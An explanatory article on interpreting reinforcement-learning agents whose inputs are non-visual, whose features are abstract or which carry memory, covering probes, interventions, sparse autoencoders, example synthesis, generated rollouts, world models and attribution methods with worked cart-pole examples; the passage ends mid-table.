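# Interpreting reinforcement-learning agents beyond vision: non-visual inputs, abstract features and memory

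## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. When the agent is a neural network, training produces its rules of behaviour as a large number of numerical weights, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Interpretability research on such agents tries to work out what the trained network computes from its inputs, what it retains, and which of those quantities determine its next action.

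The observation, $o_t$, is the agent's input at time step $t$. It may be an image, a list of numbers, a set of symbols or a piece of text. The policy is the function that turns what the agent has observed into a choice of action. It usually outputs a probability for each available action, and the program samples one according to these probabilities. Many agents also have a value function, which estimates the reward the agent will collect from now on, normally giving later rewards slightly less weight. One network often computes both, so there are two outputs to explain. A quantity inside the network may briefly raise the value estimate without changing what the agent does.

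Between input and output, the network turns each observation into a series of vectors, called its activations. A feature is a property of the situation that some unit (one entry of such a vector) or some direction (a weighted combination of entries) tracks. Researchers look at directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature more strictly. Their definition requires that the activation predict the presence of a concept, and that changing the activation change the behaviour associated with that concept. Prediction and causation need different evidence, and the tools described below differ mainly in which kind they can supply.

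For some tasks the current observation is enough. For many it isn't. A single frame of a ball game shows where the ball is and leaves open which way it is moving, and *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), an early study of game-playing agents, gives reasoning about a ball's velocity as its simple example of why memory matters. This condition, in which one observation does not reveal everything that matters for the best action, goes by the name of partial observability. A common remedy is a recurrent network, which carries a vector, the hidden state, from one step to the next:

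$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $f$ is a learned function, the same at every step, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting vector, commonly all zeros. The policy uses $h_t$ to choose the action, and the value function, if there is one, also takes $h_t$ as input. Writing out three steps gives $h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, o_1), o_2), o_3)$, so $h_3$ can depend on every observation so far. But $h_t$ has a fixed length. Information from early in the episode can affect a late action only if it fits in that vector and is preserved through each update in between.

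### The 2020 question

In 2020 Jacob Hilton and colleagues published *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of an agent that plays a platform game from its pixels. They gave the agent no memory so that explaining a decision would not require showing several frames at once. They left open three questions about agents whose inputs or features are hard to show in a picture. The first is which methods suit a network that receives something other than images. The second is about abstract features, such as relations between objects or anticipated events, which even a network that receives images may have. Hilton and colleagues asked, "will any method of generating examples be enough to understand these", or does the field need an entirely new approach? The third is how to interpret the hidden states of models with memory.

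The phrase about generating examples refers to the standard technique of the time, in which a researcher picks a unit, finds or synthesises inputs that strongly activate it, and looks for what they have in common. If they all show a coin, the unit probably detects coins.

There was little other work to draw on. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems from a series that began in December 2022, includes the same 2020 study as one of the two main attempts its author had seen to reverse-engineer a reinforcement-learning system. He adds that reinforcement learning is not his field and that the list is not comprehensive. He expected the usual techniques to work on these agents because they are neural networks, but he also expected the agents to be harder to reverse-engineer than ordinary networks.

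The 2020 question is really three questions, and each is hard for its own reason.

The first difficulty is that some inputs are not images. The controller of a walking robot, for example, might receive a vector of joint angles and joint velocities. The example-generating technique can still search for the input that excites a unit most, but it returns something like (0.31, −1.20, 0.07, 2.44). A person can interpret a photograph largely by looking at it, but cannot recognise anything in this vector. Drawing the robot in the posture that the numbers describe helps somewhat, but a still drawing leaves out the velocities, and a synthesised vector may describe a posture that no real body could take up.

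Abstract features are hard to interpret even when the input is an image. A heat map can highlight a coin, but a relation such as "the key is nearer than the enemy" has no single location on the screen to highlight. If a unit tracks that relation, every image that activates it will contain a key, an enemy and the agent, so a viewer could just as well conclude that the unit detects keys, enemies or crowded scenes. More images of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity. Anticipated events are even harder to identify this way because they have not happened yet and so appear in none of the images. A contrast set would help, meaning a set of inputs that differ only in one chosen respect, in this case the distances. *200 COP in MI* similarly recommends starting work on any agent by finding two nearly identical inputs on which it takes importantly different actions.

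With a hidden state, it is less clear what "the input that excites the unit" means. The same observation can arrive after two different histories and produce two different vectors $h_t$, while two quite different histories can end in nearly the same one. An example therefore has to be a rollout, meaning a whole recorded or simulated sequence of observations, actions and rewards, and the viewer has to guess which moment in it mattered. The vector is also hard to read because training shapes $f$ and the policy together. The hidden state can encode information in any way the policy can use, and a second training run may store the same fact along another direction. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft on the internals of one agent, describes an attempt to use the standard technique on hidden-state neurons, optimising samples to drive single neurons to their highest or lowest activity.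 Most of the neurons remained difficult to interpret. That is roughly what the argument above suggests, though one draft about one agent doesn't prove that the technique must fail.

A single agent can pose all three difficulties. For example, a robot might receive joint angles as input, have a memory and react to a fall before it happens.

### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

Three tools recur in nearly all later work, and none of them starts by asking a person to look at a picture.

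A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression which researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The agent's own weights stay frozen. The researchers run the agent, store its activation vectors $h$, label each one with the true value $y$ of the quantity (the distance to an obstacle, say), and fit a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = Wh + b$$

comes as close as possible to $y$. For a yes-or-no property, a further function turns the result into a probability. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a study of a drone-navigation agent whose control another party sometimes takes over for a while, shows what this looks like with memory. Its probes read the agent's own motion, the position of the destination, the distance to intruding aircraft and several other targets from the hidden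 state. The fitting data came from 250 simulation seeds and the test data from 250 others, so a probe could not score well by memorising particular flights. The score was one minus the squared error, after rescaling each target to a common spread. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that always guesses the average gets about 0.

Probes are restricted to linear functions because a flexible classifier can compute the property itself from simpler information in the activations, or memorise its training set. Its success is then better evidence about the classifier than about the agent. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed, which is to retrain the probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference tends to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones. Another check is to compare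 the result with that of a probe trained on activations from a network with random weights, since a probe can decode a good deal even from those.

A linear probe that passes all these checks shows that the information is present in $h$ in an accessible form, but not that the agent uses it. As Belinkov explains, the probe is trained after the network's training is over, and its score depends only on the relation between $h$ and $y$, not on what the later layers do with $h$. For example, a recurrent agent might play a ball game with the score displayed on the screen. The digits enter $f$ along with all the other pixels and may well leave a trace in $h_t$, so a probe for the score could succeed even if the paddle only follows the ball. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy demonstrated this problem in language tasks. They built datasets in which a chosen property had the same value in every example,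 so that a network had nothing to gain from tracking it, and found that probes could still learn to predict the property.

A probe's failure is ambiguous too. The information may be absent, it may be in the vector in a form that a linear map can't recover, or the agent may encode it differently than in the data used to fit the probe. In the drone study, a probe fitted on uninterrupted flights could do badly after an interruption because the memory had decayed or because the encoding had changed. To help distinguish these explanations, the study also fitted separate probes to the interrupted and uninterrupted flights and compared how well each did on its own kind of flight.

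To find out what information an agent uses, researchers intervene on it, which means changing an activation or a weight and measuring how the agent's behaviour changes. One kind of intervention subtracts from $h$ its component along the direction that a probe has found, so that this probe can no longer read the property, and tests whether the behaviour depends on what was removed. Another adds a multiple of the direction to see whether the behaviour shifts as expected. A third, activation patching, copies the relevant component from a run in which the property holds into a run in which it doesn't. If the agent then behaves as it did in the first run, the copied component carries information that the agent acts on. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into a null result, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same action by another route. A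 positive result can also mislead, because an edit can disturb several features at once, so researchers should also check the behaviours that ought to have stayed the same. In a recurrent agent, an edit to $h_t$ passes through $f$ into every later hidden state, and editing one step is a different experiment from editing all of them.

Probes and the interventions built on them share a limitation. Somebody has to think of the property first and supply labels for it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the standard version, training minimises, on average over many stored activations,

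$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}})$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, and there are usually several times as many of them as entries in $h$. Each entry of $z$ is the coefficient of one direction, and $\sigma$ typically sets negative numbers to zero. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of $h$. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the method works, each direction with a nonzero coefficient stands for one thing.

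The method does not always work. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, although the frequent and clear ones tend to recur. A general feature may also fail to activate on inputs where it should, because a more specific feature has taken over part of its direction. Recent evaluations cited in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) found that these features do not consistently beat simple linear baselines at reading off a known property. Most of this evidence comes from language models, so it is uncertain how far it applies to a small recurrent agent.

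The directions in $D$ also come without labels. To label one, researchers commonly collect the inputs on which it is most active and look for what they share. This is the example-generating technique from 2020, applied to a better-chosen unit. The autoencoder may well separate a relation from the objects that take part in it, but a person still has to recognise it as a relation.

### A corridor task for later calculations

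Real agents are too large to work through by hand, so it helps to have a task small enough for exact arithmetic.

At the start of each episode, the environment picks left or right as the rewarded side, with equal probability, and hides the choice from the agent. At step 1 the agent receives a cue, an arrow that points to the rewarded side with probability 0.8 and otherwise to the other side. At step 2 it receives a second arrow, drawn by the same rule. Given the rewarded side, the two arrows are independent, so they may disagree.

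The agent then enters a corridor, where for a fixed number of steps it can only walk forward and every observation is the same blank wall. The corridor ends at a junction that looks identical in every episode and shows neither arrow. There the agent must turn left or right, which ends the episode. It earns a reward of 1 for turning to the rewarded side and 0 for turning to the other, and delay does not reduce the reward.

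## Explaining a unit by showing examples

Hilton and colleagues tried two ways of finding images that excite a unit, both on an agent that plays CoinRun. In this game, the agent has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to collect a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level, so memorising a few is of little use. The observation is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Two small squares in its top left corner show the agent's horizontal and vertical velocity as shades of grey, so the agent can tell how fast it is moving without having a memory. After about two billion steps of training, it failed roughly one level in 200.

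The network begins with five convolutional layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the image and maps how strongly each filter responds at every position. These maps are the layer's channels. In this part of the literature, a unit is usually a channel, or a channel at one position.

### Synthesising an image from noise

Gradient-based synthesis needs only the network and a chosen unit. It starts from an image $x$ of random noise and changes the pixels, while the weights stay fixed, so that the unit's activation $a(x)$ rises. One step, in the form that *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives, is

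$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

For each pixel value, the derivative gives how much the activation would change if that value rose slightly. The constant $\eta$ sets the step size. After enough steps, the image is near a local maximum of $a$, and a person looks at it.

The method produces recognisable textures and parts of objects on GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. On the CoinRun agent it produced clouds of colour with no recognisable content, except in the first layer, where the filters are simple enough for the method to work. Hilton and colleagues tried the usual remedies, but none made the pictures noticeably better. They shifted the image by a few random pixels between steps, so that the result could not depend on exact positions. They penalised extreme colours, which only shrank the garish areas. They also maximised combinations of channels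 instead of single ones, retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated sprites, and added noise to the images. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already encountered the same failure with agents for Atari video games.

Hilton and colleagues think the cause is that the game requires so little visual ability. Suppose a small arrangement of yellow and brown pixels occurs in coins and nowhere else in the game. A filter for that arrangement is then a good coin detector for frames of CoinRun. The synthesis, however, searches all images that 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers can describe, and training did not determine how the filter should respond to most of them. This account is plausible, but retraining with random sprites, which should have made such shortcuts harder to find, did not help. Hilton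 and colleagues suggest that the altered game still allowed simple shortcuts.

### Selecting examples from play

If the trouble comes from leaving the set of real frames, one can simply stay inside it. Hilton and colleagues recorded a few thousand observations from the agent's play, spaced out so that they were not near-copies of each other, and ran them through the network. They arranged a layer's activations in a matrix $X$, with one row for every position in every observation and one column for every channel. Then they applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates

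$$X \approx UV$$

where $U$ and $V$ contain no negative numbers. Each row of $V$ is a direction, a weighted combination of channels, and the matching column of $U$ records how strongly that direction is present at each position. Because no entry is negative, one direction cannot cancel another. For each direction the researchers cut out the patches of the observations where it was strongest, and gave it a label by looking at them.

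This worked in the third of the five layers, where the researchers could label some of the 16 directions as a coin, a buzzsaw, the left end of a platform or the corner of a box. Other labels, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", show the limits of the approach. A handful of patches with little around them may also leave out part of what a direction responds to. To check for this, the researchers took each position on the screen in turn and looked for the strongest example there. They found that the coin direction also responded to the velocity square when the square was white, which happened when the agent was moving right at full speed.

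Selecting examples from real frames has a drawback that synthesizing them does not, because things that always occur together in play also occur together in the examples. If a long wall stands near every coin, the patches could look much the same whether the agent responds to the coin or the wall. The problem is worse for a relation between objects, since every top example also contains the objects themselves.

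Hilton and colleagues therefore tested some of their labels by intervention. To find the directions that mattered most for the agent's prospects, they factorised each activation's estimated contribution to the value function instead of the activations themselves. They then edited the next layer's weights so that one direction had no effect on it, and ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels. Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies hardly changed. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. The labels were therefore correct but incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, far more than the edited agent had lost with the buzzsaws visible. The edited agent could evidently still detect many buzzsaws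 by some route that the pictures had not revealed.

### The diversity hypothesis

The readable directions stood for objects, and the CoinRun level generator varies how objects are arranged. The game has few sprites and simple rules of motion, and features in the corresponding early and late layers were hard to read. Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis to generalise this pattern. They expect a network to develop readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if, and only if, its training situations vary enough at that level. Without that variety, they reason, an agent can memorise specifics and gains nothing from a general feature.

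They trained two agents on each of several sets of levels, ranging in size from 100 to 100,000. Two researchers then judged whether eight features of each agent were interpretable, without knowing how many levels it had trained on. Averaged over agents and judges, about 20% of features were interpretable at 100 levels and about 84% at 100,000. Over the same range, the share of unseen levels that agents completed rose from about 63% to 99%. One agent trained on 100 levels had a value estimate that rose smoothly through each level, as if it had memorised how many steps remained, and the features behind this estimate picked out irrelevant background objects.

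The judgements were noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess the number of levels from the value curves, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven. If it also holds for memory, a recurrent agent should develop a readable record of past events only when training varies those events enough.

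### What a maximum can tell

Convincing pictures from GoogLeNet are not necessarily a reliable guide to the units behind them. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on the same architecture, also called Inception-V1. They used units of the last layer because each stands for a known class, such as "cat". If a synthesised cat image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They measured this layer by layer with a rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and similarity rose only in the last third. They also showed that somebody with access to a network can make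 its synthesised images show almost anything while barely changing how it handles photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that would apply even to a method that always found the true maximum. Suppose a researcher knows which inputs excite a unit most and least, along with the activations they produce, $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$, and wants to predict the activation on a new input. Guessing the midpoint every time is never wrong by more than $(a_{\max} - a_{\min})/2$. For neural networks in general, no rule that predicts from the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit there is another possible unit with the same extremes on which the rule errs by at least that much. No rule can even guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

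For example, one CoinRun unit might respond only to coins, while another might respond to coins and, almost as strongly, to every box. The image that activates each unit most could be the same picture of a coin, although the two units would affect the agent's behaviour very differently.

This result concerns the worst case. A trained unit may be better behaved than the counterexample in the proof, and a researcher who also looks at inputs with middling activations has information that the theorem does not consider. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for exploration, though not for confirming a hypothesis, and always together with examples from real data. Researchers continue to use it. *SALVE* (2025), for example, applies image synthesis with random transformations to the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in image networks. Choosing a better unit may well give a clearer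 image, but the image still shows only what activates that unit most strongly.

### Generating possible game states

Rupprecht and colleagues sought a compromise between free synthesis and recorded frames. They recorded 10,000 frames of an agent's play and used them to train a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a frame into a probability distribution over short vectors, here of 100 numbers, and the decoder turns such a vector back into a frame. Training also keeps these distributions close to a standard Gaussian, so a random vector drawn from that Gaussian normally decodes into something that looks like the game.

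An ordinary autoencoder of this type loses details that an agent needs. The ball in the game Pong covers very few pixels, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore gave more weight to pixels that the agent's policy was sensitive to, and added a penalty whenever the agent's outputs on the reconstruction differed from its outputs on the original. They tested this by having agents play while seeing only reconstructed frames. In Pong, the agent averaged 14 points with real frames, −8 with a plain autoencoder's reconstructions and 14 with the full model's. In Q\*bert, it averaged 64 with real frames and 31 with the full model's reconstructions, so these still lacked something important.

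The search then takes place among the short vectors. With $G$ for the decoder and $A$ for the agent's outputs, it looks for a vector $u$ that makes

$$E(u) = T\big(A(G(u))\big) + \alpha R(u)$$

small. The function $T$ expresses what the researcher wants to see, $R$ penalises vectors that the Gaussian makes unlikely, and $\alpha$ balances the two. Most of the Atari agents output a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the reward to come if the agent takes that action now. The researcher can ask for a state in which one particular action has a high Q-value, or one in which even the best action has a low one. For the best action they used a smooth substitute for the maximum,

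$$\frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

where $q_i$ is the Q-value of action $i$. For two actions worth 1 and 3, and $\beta = 2$, this comes to about 2.96. A third kind of target asks for a large gap between the best and the worst action, which tends to produce critical moments.

In Seaquest, a submarine game, the only sensible action when oxygen is low is to go up, yet the examples generated for every action included low-oxygen states. This suggested that the agent had not learned to surface. Rupprecht and colleagues then watched it play and found that suffocation was its main cause of death. They could have found this in the recorded frames, but reviewing a handful of generated ones was quicker.

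Their driving experiment is more ambiguous. They trained an agent in a simulator where pedestrians cross only when it is safe, then generated pictures of states with low expected reward. The pictures showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but never a pedestrian about to be hit. They concluded that the agent had not learned how serious such a collision is, and as predicted, it ran people over in a second simulator with distracted pedestrians. But the decoder had learned only from careful pedestrians, so it may have been unable to draw a careless one even if the agent had learned the danger. The method can produce new scenes, since the average generated state differed clearly from its nearest training frame in about a quarter of its pixels, but recombining familiar elements is easier than inventing an event that is absent from the data.

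All these targets concern the agent's outputs, but the mathematics would also allow a hidden unit as the target. The method cannot supply the history behind a recurrent agent's hidden state, however, because it generates one observation at a time (a few consecutive frames in the driving experiments).

### Generating whole rollouts

In *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a talk from the AI Safety Camp research programme, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues proposed generating the history too. The slides and the unfinished draft *Saliency as causality* describe the same method, which relies on distinguishing two places where an agent can keep information.

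An agent can store information in its hidden state or in the world. If it presses a light switch, its later observations will show a lit room, and it can act on that without having retained anything in its network. The draft uses the term external memory for this. The agent can't use external memory in the corridor task of the previous section, because it can only walk forward past identical walls. If it could walk along either side and see which side it was on, it could move to the left after seeing a left arrow and stay there. At the junction, it could then decide where to turn from its position, even with no hidden state, and someone who studied only the network would not find the memory.

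Tracing causes through external memory by gradients requires an environment that has gradients, and most game programs have none. So the team trained a recurrent network to imitate the environment and placed the agent, with its weights frozen, inside it. Schematically, with $e_t$ for the state of the simulator and $a_t$ for the agent's action, each step computes

$$e_t = s(e_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad o_t = d(e_t), \qquad h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t)$$

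The functions $s$ and $d$ belong to the simulator, and $f$ and $\pi$ to the agent. A change in $h_{t-1}$ can now reach $h_t$ by two routes. If the earlier simulator state stays fixed, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dh_t}{dh_{t-1}} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} + \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial o_t}\,\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial a_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial a_{t-1}}{\partial h_{t-1}}$$

The first term is the effect through the agent's memory, and the second is the effect through an action and its consequences. The factor $\partial o_t/\partial a_{t-1}$ is unavailable in the real game, so the simulator estimates it.

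The whole system is the decoder of a variational autoencoder, so a single vector determines an entire rollout. Chiswick and colleagues could optimise that vector as Rupprecht and colleagues did, but with targets that extend over time. These included a high or low value estimate, an estimate that rises or falls between the first and second half of the sequence, a chosen series of actions, and the activation of a single neuron in the hidden state. The draft also describes runs with an untrained agent and with a fixed rule that always jumps right, because a simulator that works for only one agent would be of little use for tracing causes. The simulated game remained roughly realistic in these runs.

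The team could make little sense of most single neurons, even from whole rollouts. The draft offers an explanation from neuroscience, where neurons involved in a task often respond to several aspects of it at once. The team therefore looked for combinations of many neurons along which the hidden state varied most, and generated rollouts for those. The pictures looked "more meaningful", but the draft has only the placeholder "XYZ" where it should name the features.

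The draft's causal experiments also lack statistics, with a to-do note in place of each, so readers can't tell how large or reliable the effects were. The team used gradients to estimate how much each direction contributed to an action, and found that a direction associated with buzzsaws contributed to a jump over one. Then, while the agent was running, whenever its hidden state was about to move in the buzzsaw direction, they moved it in the direction associated with boxes instead. The agent can safely land on boxes, and with this change it jumped onto buzzsaws "much more often". A similar exchange between the directions for chasms with and without an island led to more deaths in chasms. These are the right experiments because they predict a specific mistake rather than just worse play.

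The simulator was also modest, with one recurrent layer of 1,024 units. The team turned off the game's backgrounds to make simulation easier, and simulated games sometimes continued after the agent had reached the coin. The simulator always followed the agent's most probable action, so it never showed behaviour that results from less likely choices. The method requires a fully differentiable agent.

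### Drawing a picture from the hidden state

A different approach is to skip the search and turn a hidden state directly into an image. Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, tried this without an agent, on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to fixed rules. A recurrent network learns to predict a later grid, such as the fourth, from the first. An encoder turns the first grid into a hidden state, the same recurrent layers update that state three times, and a decoder turns the final state into a picture. Training does not use the second and third grids. After training, the researchers applied the decoder to the intermediate hidden states and compared the resulting pictures with the grids that the rules produce.

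With $s_1, \dots, s_m$ for the true grids and $p_1, \dots, p_n$ for the pictures, their score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=2}^{m-1} \mathrm{match}(p_i, s_j)}{\min(n,\, m-2)}$$

A picture scores 1 if at least 95% of its cells agree with a grid, but only 0.5 if an earlier picture already matched that grid. With four grids and two pictures, a perfect score is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The threshold is fairly lenient, because a picture can get 20 cells of a 20 × 20 grid wrong and still match.

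The average score was 0.99 with three steps and 0.93 with four. These scores depend partly on how the model was trained. The researchers had also trained the encoder and decoder to reproduce the first grid without the recurrent layers in between, which encourages the whole network to use a code that the decoder can read. Without this training, the score with three steps fell to 0.56. It was 0.40 when each step had its own weights. When the network had two steps to predict three steps of the game, so that no simple correspondence was possible, the score was 0.74 with further training to make the decoder's pictures look like genuine grids, and 0.15 without it.

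A hidden state can contain a picture of a situation that appears in no input, so it may also be possible to decode events that an agent anticipates. But the correct intermediate grids are known in the Game of Life, and there is no equivalent for an agent considering a move. A decoder trained to produce plausible pictures might then show something the agent's network does not represent. Wichers and colleagues also tried the idea on a larger network trained on chess and report that it did not work.

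### Simulators built on newer world models

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, and these models have improved a great deal since the CoinRun simulator. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists passing reward gradients through learned dynamics among the main ways to train a policy, and notes that this method is highly sensitive to the model's accuracy. World models have also become easier to inspect. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) used linear probes on two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, which simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. The probes could read object positions and the score, and shifting the hidden states along the probes' directions changed the predictions accordingly. With such a simulator, one might trace an agent's action back to a named variable of the environment, whereas the CoinRun method gave only directions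 that someone still had to interpret.

Some agents now have their own world model, which the CoinRun draft had expected would make the method easier to scale. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) used such an agent, based on DreamerV3, which learned a household task in a small grid world. Alongside the usual model, they trained a reverse one that predicts the previous state from a later state and an action. A user who wonders why the agent did not take some action can then see a picture of the state in which, according to the model, the agent would have taken it.

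Singh and colleagues tested the pictures on 70 people, who had to work out what somebody had changed in the environment to make the agent fail. People who saw the pictures were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those who didn't. Both groups did worse when the missing object was not essential to the task (27.0% with the pictures and 3.0% without). The agents had been deliberately overfitted to one unchanging environment so that a single change would disrupt them, and a more flexible agent may not have one expected scene for the model to draw. The study measured what people concluded from a picture. Putting the agent in the pictured state and checking whether it takes the action would be a separate test.

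*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) optimises the input to a modern simulator so that it produces a target outcome. The simulators are video diffusion models, which turn random noise into a video of what follows from a robot's or a car's actions. For given actions, the noise determines which possible future appears, so Seo and colleagues optimise the noise. A vision-language model scores how well the video fits a description such as "the coffee beans spill", and additional plausibility terms keep the noise statistically similar to the noise used in training. This raised the share of failures that the simulator revealed from 54% to 94%. In a simple test with a known model car, leaving out the plausibility terms led to many failures that could not have happened.

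Seo and colleagues' method resembles the CoinRun method only in part. They fix the sequence of actions in advance, so no gradient passes through an agent, and their target is an event that someone has described in words. Nobody can write such a description for a unit whose meaning is unknown, although the unit's activation could in principle replace the score if the agent were part of the loop. Their experiments also support the worry about the careful pedestrians, since a driving simulator with no collisions in its training data could not produce collisions, however strong the optimisation was.

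Even good simulators are poor at reproducing how an agent fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same robot policies in seven world models and in reference environments. On one set of simulated two-armed tasks, the models' frequencies for different types of failure were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. The study also tested pairs of similar conditions between which a policy's success rate dropped, for example because an object had moved, and the models understated the change in 95.2% of cases. Someone who generates rollouts to understand an agent can detect a failure that appears only in the simulator by running the agent in the real environment. This check helps much less with a failure that the simulator left out, because no generated rollout will have shown where to look.

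## Policies that read numbers or symbols

A controller that balances a pole on a moving cart can work from four numbers: the cart's position $x$ and velocity $v$, the pole's angle $\theta$ from upright, and its angular velocity $\omega$. Each input has a name, so its meaning is clear without a picture, but how much it contributes to the policy's output remains unclear. Attribution methods divide the output among the inputs, which can be done by hand when there are only four.

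Suppose the policy chooses between pushing the cart left and right, and positive numbers point right. With made-up weights, it computes a score $f$ and from it the probability $p$ of pushing right:

$$f = 0.5x + v + 10\theta + 2\omega, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

In the state $x = 1$, $v = -0.5$, $\theta = 0.3$, $\omega = -1$ (in metres, radians and seconds), the pole leans right but is swinging back. The four terms are 0.5, −0.5, 3 and −2, so $f = 1$ and $p = 0.731$. The methods work the same way on a real network, although its score would not be such a simple sum.

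### Integrated gradients

The gradient gives the change in $p$ for a small change in an input, so it can understate the effect of a larger change where the curve is flat. If the pole leans by 0.3 and the other three inputs are zero, $p$ is 0.953. Multiplying the gradient by the angle gives only 0.14, although tilting the pole from upright to this angle raises $p$ by 0.45.

Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline state $s'$ to the actual state $s$:

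$$\mathrm{IG}_i(s) = (s_i - s'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial p\big(s' + \alpha(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions always sum to $p(s) - p(s')$. In practice, a program approximates the integral in steps, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) says 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5%. The CoinRun attributions in the previous section came from applying the same method to a hidden layer.

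In the pole example, the score changes at a constant rate along the line, so each input receives a share of the change in $p$ in proportion to its share of the change in $f$. With $w_i$ for the weight of input $i$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(s) = w_i(s_i - s'_i)\,\frac{p(s)-p(s')}{f(s)-f(s')}$$

The baseline is a centred, motionless cart with an upright pole, where $f = 0$ and $p = 0.5$. The fraction is then 0.231, so the angle receives 3 × 0.231 = 0.693. The angular velocity receives −0.462 because the pole's swing back towards upright reduces the need for a push to the right.

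The choice of units does not affect these attributions, a property that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists as affine scale invariance. If the angle were in degrees and the weight adjusted to match, its attribution would still be 0.693, but its gradient would be about 57 times smaller. This matters for a controller whose inputs mix metres, radians and speeds.

The attributions depend on the baseline. For images, people often use a black image, but a list of sensor readings has no obvious equivalent. The baseline could be the state a tenth of a second earlier instead of the upright pole. Suppose the angle was then 0.4, the position 1.05 and both velocities the same as now. The probability of pushing right has since fallen from 0.883 to 0.731, and nearly all of this drop is attributed to the angle (−0.149). The angular velocity has an attribution of zero because it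 has not changed.

Depending on the baseline, the angle can correctly be called the main reason to push right or the main reason to push right less than before. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* called the choice of baseline an open research question. It may have no general answer, because choosing a baseline is part of deciding what to ask. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline.

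### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament with 100 seats, in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. Any two parties together have a majority, so each of the three has a Shapley value of one third, even the party with 2 seats.

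For a policy, the players are the inputs. Let $F$ be the set of all $n$ inputs and $g(C)$ the output when only the inputs in the set $C$ are known. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[g(C\cup\{i\}) - g(C)\big]$$

The contribution of input $i$ is the change in output when $i$ is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time. This is the only rule that meets four conditions. The contributions must add up to $g(F) - g(\emptyset)$. Two inputs that always make the same difference must have equal contributions, and an input that never makes a difference must have a contribution of zero. For a random mixture of two policies, the contributions must be the same mixture of each policy's contributions.

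In the pole example, one can treat an unknown input as zero. Revealing the angle first raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.953, while revealing it last raises $p$ from 0.119 to 0.731. The average increase over all 24 orders is 0.528. The table compares this with the two integrated-gradients results; small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

| Input | Value | Integrated gradients, upright baseline | Integrated gradients, earlier state as baseline | Shapley value, unknown inputs set to zero |
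|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 0.116 | −0.004 | 0.088 |
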